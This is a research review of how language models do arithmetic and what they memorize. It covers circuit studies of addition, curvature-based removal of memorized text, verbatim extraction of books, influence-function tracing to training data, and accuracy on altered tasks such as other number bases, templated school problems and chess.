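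### One sum, three accounts

Arithmetic is a better test of generalization than geography, because a model can in principle compute sums it has never seen. Three research groups have described how language models add two small numbers. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is a convenient example for comparing their accounts.

**A bag of heuristics.** Nikankin and colleagues found that in the second half of Llama3-8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for accurate arithmetic. They plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt and found simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number was even, when the result left a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers were equal. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

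On this account, 36 + 59 activates many neurons whose rules it satisfies. One might respond to results in the nineties, another to results that end in 5, and a third to the first number being even. Some raise the scores of suitable answers directly, and others supply information to later layers. Each has a small effect, but more of them support 95 than any other answer.

Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other heuristics still supported the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in training. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every version. The heuristics had built up gradually, with no sign of the switch between methods that occurs in grokking.

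When the model answered incorrectly, the heuristic neurons that matched the prompt gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it answered correctly. Some did not activate when their rule applied, and others added little support for the correct answer. A shortage of rules was not the cause, since prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right.

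**A helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, nine values capture much of the representation of a number a. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period T corresponds to a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. Together with the straight line for a, the circles form a generalized helix, a spiral in many dimensions. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle, much as in the modular-addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues found.

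| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles help separate neighbouring answers. The answers 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle for 100 but opposite each other on the circle for 2. However, 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model also needs the line or some other indication of size to tell them apart.

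In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number and inserting activity for the right one. Inserting the real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. A fitted helix with nine values raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no such effect.

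The researchers could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but other formulas could produce the same result. The helix also explained less than the statistical summary did for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, where features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, where a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

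Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature for 6 and 9 as part of a lookup table for single-digit sums, which the model also uses outside arithmetic prompts. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature was also active on a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a starting time of 6 minutes past the hour.

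When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add, so its description is not good evidence of how it adds.

### How far the accounts agree

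The three descriptions overlap considerably. The circle for 10 contains the same information as the last-digit path, and the line and the circle for 100 can give a rough size. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics also concern a range or a remainder. A neuron whose activity follows a wave with period 10, peaking when the sum ends in 5, could count as a heuristic for "ends in 5" in one study and as a neuron that takes input from the helix in another. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such waves. They fitted formulas built from them to about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and the formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the neurons' real activity.

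| Account | What the model has stored | How it reaches 95 | Regime it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Many narrow rules about ranges, remainders and digits | Many rules each add a little support | Mostly interpolation, through overlapping partial matches |
| Helix | A position on a line and four circles for each number | Adds angles in the same way for any pair | Composition, if the combining step is general |
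| Parallel paths | A table of single-digit sums and rough estimates of size | Combines a last digit with an estimate | A mixture of all three |

The disagreement is about how a model combines the two numbers. It may have a general rule, with one operation that adds the angles for every pair, or it may use separate groups of neurons for different ranges and remainders, which could leave some pairs uncovered. Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like representations only part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their method may be one of several that a model uses together. The models also differ. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, while the main evidence for heuristics comes from the closely related Llama3-8B.

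Neither the helix nor the heuristics gives perfect results in these models. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. But complete memorization is a poor explanation of how they add. None of the three groups found a separate entry for each sum, and a feature that responds to any pair ending in 6 and 9 is useful for many sums.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examines GPT-NeoX-20B, where attention also carries the numbers to the last position and feed-forward layers combine them. The model did well with two numbers but got at most 12% right on prompts with three, such as "75 + 16 − 48". In 62% of these cases, the researchers could detect no more than one of the three numbers in what attention had carried forward. The model may therefore have been able to combine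 the numbers but failed to gather them at the last position. However, the detection method is imperfect, because it often showed only one number in two-number sums as well.

The three accounts also cover only numbers that a model reads as single tokens, up to a few hundred or a thousand. A model that reads each digit separately has to combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues note that it might add by a different method.

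### Removing what few examples use

Another approach is to look for memorized material across the model's weights without tracing a circuit for each task. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, that is, when many weights change in a particular combination.

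For a single memorized passage, curvature tends to be high, because a small change to the weights that store it can spoil the recitation. Averaged over many passages, though, directions that only one passage uses tend to have lower curvature than directions that many passages share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized passage and zero for 999 others, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with all 1,000 passages and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. Directions of low average curvature should therefore contain the material that few passages use.

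Computing the curvature of every direction in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the language model OLMo-2 7B and recorded two things for each weight matrix: the activity that entered it, and how sensitive the loss was to changes in its output. From these records they rewrote the matrix W as a sum of simple parts,

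W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a pattern in the input, uᵢ a pattern in the output and Cᵢⱼ the strength of the connection between them. The estimated curvature of each part is λᵢ × μⱼ. The factor μⱼ is large if the input pattern is common and strong, and λᵢ is large if the loss is sensitive to the output pattern. They kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this only in layers 23 to 25 and only for two of the three feed-forward matrices in each.

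Before the edit, the model could reproduce the next 48 tokens exactly for nearly all of a set of memorized training passages. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With a rival method that learns to suppress a given list of passages, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

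The researchers also tried the edit on an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, the network gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label it had memorized for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Like Zhang and colleagues' networks, this one had learned the pattern as well as the exceptions, but the stored exceptions had been overriding the pattern.

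Other abilities of the language model fell between recitation and reasoning:

| Type of task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. In mathematics, the edit could damage the calculation but leave the reasoning intact. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original until it reached 20 + 80 + 160, which it gave as 220 instead of 260.

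*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company behind the research, compares this to mental arithmetic in people, who rely on memorized multiplication tables. The result fits the bag of heuristics well, since very few passages need a rule for results between 150 and 180. But low average curvature means only that a direction is rarely important, and most text doesn't need a precise procedure for addition either. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the edit might have damaged a structure like the helix. Their experiment separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the division between rules and memorized material.

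### The same sum in words, code and other languages

A rule for addition should work for "two plus five" as well as for "2 + 5". de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The problems involved adding and subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits each. They defined a circuit as the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest attribution scores, and also measured how much each model's circuit for each written format overlapped with its circuit for numerals.

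| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Overlap here is the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.145 means they share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

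Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was too weak to be statistically significant. The researchers also measured how strongly each problem engaged the numeral circuit. When a worded problem barely engaged it, the model almost always got the answer wrong. When the problem engaged it strongly, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. This pattern makes sense if a model has to read the words correctly, send the numbers to the circuit and then calculate correctly.

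The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal than neuron overlap, predicted correct answers about as well as overlap did in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues have no theory of why overlap and accuracy are correlated, and they did not determine what the shared neurons compute.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared what such neurons do in three Llama models when problems are written as symbols, word problems or Python code. The format again mattered, with Llama-3-8B getting 75.4% of multiplications right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. Yet a small core of neurons was important in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons active in the later feed-forward layers preserved most of the model's performance, and removing them caused a steep drop. Removing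 an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in the same circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. That is plausible, but the test is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the copied activity comes from late layers, where the answer is already forming. Copying it may therefore supply the answer without correcting the calculation.

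Only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, although the categories usually overlapped. In the best case, the figure was 53.9%.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found that five models used similar circuits for sums written in numerals and in English number words. The models used a different circuit when they had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words instead of calculating it, so the circuit depended more on the task than on the symbols in the input. The arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for grammar.

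This need not conflict with the modest overlap that de Varda and colleagues report, because Kisako and colleagues compared connections between whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, while de Varda and colleagues compared single neurons. Two formats can use the same block but different neurons within it. De Varda and colleagues also included problems that the models got wrong, whereas Naganna and colleagues identified neurons only from correct answers, where the models are most likely to be using a shared circuit.

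## Tracing language models' answers to their training data

Researchers can study how a model produces an answer by examining its circuits. They can also search its training text, because an answer that the model recalls must have a source there. They use three main methods for this search.

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix prompting | Give the model the start of a known text and compare its continuation with the original | The model has stored the passage, if the match is long enough | Stored text that the prompt does not bring out |
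| Corpus search | Look for the answer, or parts of it, in the training text | The model could have recalled the answer | Paraphrases, translations and near-copies |
| Influence functions | Estimate how the answer would change if training had left out a document | Which documents mattered most | Documents outside the sample |

### When a continuation counts as memorized

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Newer versions calculate the probability that it would do so,

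p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct next token given everything before it. This product is usually tiny. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% would still reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They also ran the test on a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of that threshold.

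Short matches are much weaker evidence, because a good model can often predict the next few words of a text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. They used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries written after training ended.

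| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-match rate, estimated from the later entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the matches at 10 tokens, but almost none at 50. The only 50-token match among the later entries turned out to be text that was in the training data.

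*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) uses the same reasoning to criticize a study that reported recovering up to 85 to 90% of some books. The study counted every run of five matching words, and it generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book contained, using prompts that summarized the book's passages in order. With that method, a phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily match by coincidence.

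A passage can fail the test and still be stored in the weights. In the 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that could not have been in the training data. They counted a passage as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorized passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so generating one at a thousand attempts per second would take longer than the age of the universe.

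### Whole books

For the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, and less than 2% of most of the 200 books. Yet it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. It had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. The average over many texts is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one text a model has memorized.

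These figures are lower bounds. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of context instead of 50, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. For some other books, longer prompts made little difference.

Commercial models have also stored whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order.

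| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorized, because the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorized much more. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

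These results fit the earlier estimates of capacity, which leave ample room for a selection of books.

### What gets memorized

Repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of memorization. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed duplicate passages from the training data and retrained the models, which then reproduced less text word for word. Results from the book study fit this pattern, since the seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear all over the internet.

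How much a model memorizes a text also depends on how much other text it is trained on. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The models trained on the larger corpus memorized the inserted texts less, because those texts made up a smaller share of the data.

Larger models memorize more, but memorization varies more between model families than with size. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, using prompts and continuations of 32 tokens. The memorized share rose steadily with size within each family but differed up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, trained only on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%.

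Newer models don't consistently memorize more or less than older ones. OLMo 3 had a lower memorization rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, probably because its training corpus was larger. But among the Llama models in the book study, each new generation typically memorized more of specific books than the last.

In the Pythia family, about three quarters of the memorized sequences were code, mathematical expressions or other text with a strict format. The share of ordinary prose rose from 5.5% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 8.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Memorized sequences also tended to contain more common tokens, though Chen and colleagues found many exceptions in both directions.

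Much of this storage happens early in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed passages through the training of the Pythia models. Within the first 1% of training, the 1-billion-parameter model already had a lower loss on passages it would eventually memorize than on similar passages. By step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through, it correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in the passages it would memorize. Its scores on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. So unlike the small networks that grokked modular arithmetic, this model stored passages while it was learning general patterns.

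When a memorized passage appeared more than five times in the training data, learning from other text afterwards tended to undo what the model had stored, and each repetition restored it. Other text interfered little, on average, with memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, which may be why they survived without repetition. This explanation is still tentative, because Eichin and colleagues based it on only 32 passages of each kind and on simulated training steps. Exact recitation is also a somewhat fragile measure of memorization, since they could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably due to small numerical differences between computers.

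### Memorization in code models

The problems used to test code models are often public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for signs of this in eight models on 19 sets of programming tasks. They made small changes to each task that a person would ignore, and increased them step by step. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance between one step and the next. They reasoned that a small change can abruptly disrupt a stored answer, whereas a general method should lose accuracy gradually.

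StarCoder scored up to 0.8 on APPS, a dataset that was part of its training data. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most datasets. Researchers had long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes had also leaked into training data, but all the models scored low on them, with 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and below 0.1 on CVEFixes.

Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalizing on these two sets, but the scores are indirect evidence. They acknowledge that a large drop can also mean that the model never learned the technique the task requires. A small drop is ambiguous too, because if a model does badly on the original task, its score cannot fall much.

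### Searching the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can search it directly. Tools such as WIMBD and infini-gram index whole corpora, which makes it practical to search hundreds of billions of tokens for a phrase. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) used these tools to study which abilities correlate with how often matching phrases appear in the training text. They worked mainly with the Pythia models and their training corpus, the Pile, which contains about 207 billion tokens.

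They paired phrases from each question with related phrases from its answer and calculated

number of times both phrases occur in the same document ÷ number of times the question phrase occurs.

As an invented example, if "capital of Australia" occurs 1,000 times and "Canberra" appears in the same document in 600 of those cases, the ratio is 0.6. The researchers then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answer phrases with higher ratios.

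| Task | Link between phrase frequency and the model's probabilities | As models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Correlation above 0.35 at its strongest | The link strengthens |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Correlation above 0.25 at its strongest | The link weakens |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | Models produce more phrase pairs absent from the Pile |
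| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | Models' rankings of phrases diverge further from the corpus |

Wang and colleagues call the correlation "distributional memorization". It could reflect what this report calls rote memorization or interpolation, since a model can learn that two phrases go together without storing any one document. The mathematics result is weak evidence of generalization because the Pythia models solved under 5% of those problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain.

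The researchers also rewrote the instructions in the prompt using phrases that were more or less common in the training text. For Pythia 6.9B, accuracy on trivia was 17% with the common phrasing and 9% with the rare one. On mathematics, it was 2.6% with the common phrasing and 2.8% with the rare one, a difference too small to mean much.

A match in the corpus does not prove that the model recalled the answer. Any large corpus contains "7 − 4 = 3", but a model that can subtract doesn't need to recall it. A model can also complete predictable text without having memorized it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models completed some passages that researchers had filtered out of the training data. Several were lists with an obvious continuation, such as the letters of the alphabet or consecutive dates. In the 2026 study, Cooper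 and colleagues object that near-copies of the filtered passages remained in the training data, so some of the completions may have been recall.

That objection also explains why finding no match does not prove that a model reasoned. Gan and colleagues describe work on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a passage from many partly overlapping versions, none identical to it, so an exact search would find nothing. An exact search would also miss the same fact in another language, and a search of the main corpus doesn't cover text that developers used only in later stages of training. Even if no version of the answer exists anywhere, the model may have interpolated from similar questions.

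### Estimating a document's influence

Feldman's definition of memorization measures a training example's effect by retraining the network without it, which is rarely affordable for a language model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge to training data, checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

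influence of document d = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_d.

Here f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer, and L_d is its loss on the document. The slopes ∇L_d show how training on the document would move each weight, and the slopes ∇f show how each weight affects the answer. H is the curvature of the total training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. Without H, the formula would be a gradient kernel, the similarity score from the theory of interpolation.

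Suppose a model with a single weight learns to predict the average of its training examples, which are 2, 4 and 9. It predicts 5, but if we remove the 9 and retrain, it predicts 3, a drop of 2. The influence formula estimates a drop of only 1.33, because it treats the removal as a very small change. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be within 0.1% of the true effect. For a large language model, researchers also have to approximate H, which adds errors that are harder to measure.

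Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. For every question, they ranked 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's response.

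| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the procedure in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The sample did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. In a random part of it, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them did not rank among the top 500. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or code.

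The documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, even though the numbers differed. Answers to different factual questions mostly had little overlap in the documents that influenced them. To check whether similar wording caused the overlap among slope questions, the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in each answer.

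This is good evidence that the models did not look up complete solutions to these problems, but it does not show that they applied a general rule. Many influential documents contain similar worked calculations, some with similar numbers, and a model that interpolates between worked examples would also depend on such documents.

The main limitation is that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample of 5 million. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. They also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and measured influence only through the feed-forward layers. In the larger model, the highest-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The opposite would be expected if reasoning draws on a broader set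 of documents. The researchers say noise may explain this result.

Later experiments changed the training data to test whether learning procedures helps a model. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that training first on data generated by simple algorithms improves algorithmic skills, and that different kinds of data improve different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), such data also improved scores on two tests of common sense. These experiments avoid the approximations in influence functions and show that learning procedures can help with other tasks, but they cannot show whether a model used a procedure to reach a particular answer.

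## Testing language models on altered and unfamiliar tasks

Searching training text and tracing circuits both require material that companies keep secret for most commercial models. Anyone who can query a model can run a simpler test by changing a task so that the rule stays the same but the questions become less familiar, then checking whether the model remains as accurate.

In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 58 is 94. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, it is 105. In the right-hand column, 6 + 8 makes one nine with five left over, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 3 + 5 + 1 makes one nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. A model that has learned column addition only has to carry at a different number, but one that relies on stored sums, or on similar ones, may well answer 94 because nearly all the sums in its training text are in base 10.

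Accuracy on an altered task is imperfect evidence of whether a model has learned the rule. It may drop because the model misinterpreted the instructions or because the altered task is harder, and it may hold steady because the altered version is also common in the training text.

### Other bases and unlikely answers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in at least one altered form. The altered forms included adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, working with an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped places. Accuracy was consistently lower on the altered forms, though mostly still above chance. In arithmetic it sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

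To check that the models understood the instructions, the researchers also asked an easier question about each altered task, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its drop in accuracy on the altered tasks.

Models that did well on the usual form of a task tended to do well on the altered form too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models only recited. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. They attribute this to memorized base-10 answers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so more practice with the base-10 procedure seems at least as likely an explanation.

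*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that a model trained to predict text should favour likely text, even when a question has only one right answer. It therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, and that the wording of the question would have a smaller effect. Shift ciphers provide one test. A shift of 13 letters turns "stay" into "fgnl", and a shift of 12 turns it into "efmk". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, but shifts of 13 are far more common on the internet.

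In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers later tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers). It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, where earlier models had shown large gaps. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Differences reappeared when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

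o1-preview also still did better when the correct answer was likely text. It decoded 92% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was very likely and 47% when it was very unlikely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased toward likely words as it writes out its steps, or may select a line of reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. In both cases, it could be using the right procedure while its learned bias toward likely text overrides some of the results.

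### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues altered problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics questions. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reproduce one of the templates, about a cook who peels a items a minute and fries b items in t minutes. The time needed for n items is

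n/a + (n/b) × t.

If the cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and fries 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 15 minutes to peel and 30 to fry, or 45 minutes in total. If the cook peels 12 clams a minute and fries 40 in 15 minutes, 120 clams take 10 minutes to peel and 45 to fry, or 55 minutes in total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that accuracy was consistently lower on the variants than on the originals. They saw this as evidence that the models were not really reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with stricter statistics. Fifty variants of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, so they gave each template its own level of difficulty and fitted

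log-odds of a right answer = ease of the template + β × v + γ × s,

where v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and s measures the size of the numbers in the question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For the shrimps s is about 5.2, and for the clams it is about 5.9.

Without the last term, only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. Accounting for the size of the numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. Larger numbers also no longer made a significant difference when the models wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation. This suggests that at least one small model, phi-2, set the problems up correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose worse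 results they could not explain by anything other than learned patterns.

The retest weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a drop of a few percentage points can be real and still not reach statistical significance. The retest also left out a second part of *GSM-Symbolic*, which added irrelevant statements to the problems. It covered only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

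Random variants may also miss a model's weak spots. Mondorf and colleagues searched each template for the variants most likely to cause errors. They recorded a model's average internal activity h while it wrote out a solution, and measured how unusual that activity was:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here μ is the average activity over 200 correct solutions from the same template, and Σ describes how those solutions vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong solution to a school problem had a larger distance than a right one about 80% of the time. The search changed one name or number at a time and kept the variants with the largest distances. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much on these variants as on random ones.

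At moderate distances the models mostly made small arithmetic errors, but at large ones their reasoning often went badly wrong. A model with a general method for the problem could still make arithmetic errors, but its reasoning would be less likely to fail because the names and numbers had changed. These tests used models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, all well behind the current best models.

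### Chess from openings to random boards

Chess has fixed rules and a vast number of possible positions, some of which appear in thousands of recorded games. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to build a test with three levels of familiarity and 500 positions at each level:

- *Common openings* had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
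- *Unseen but ordinary positions* came from ten random legal moves by each side, and were absent from the database.
- *Random placements* had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

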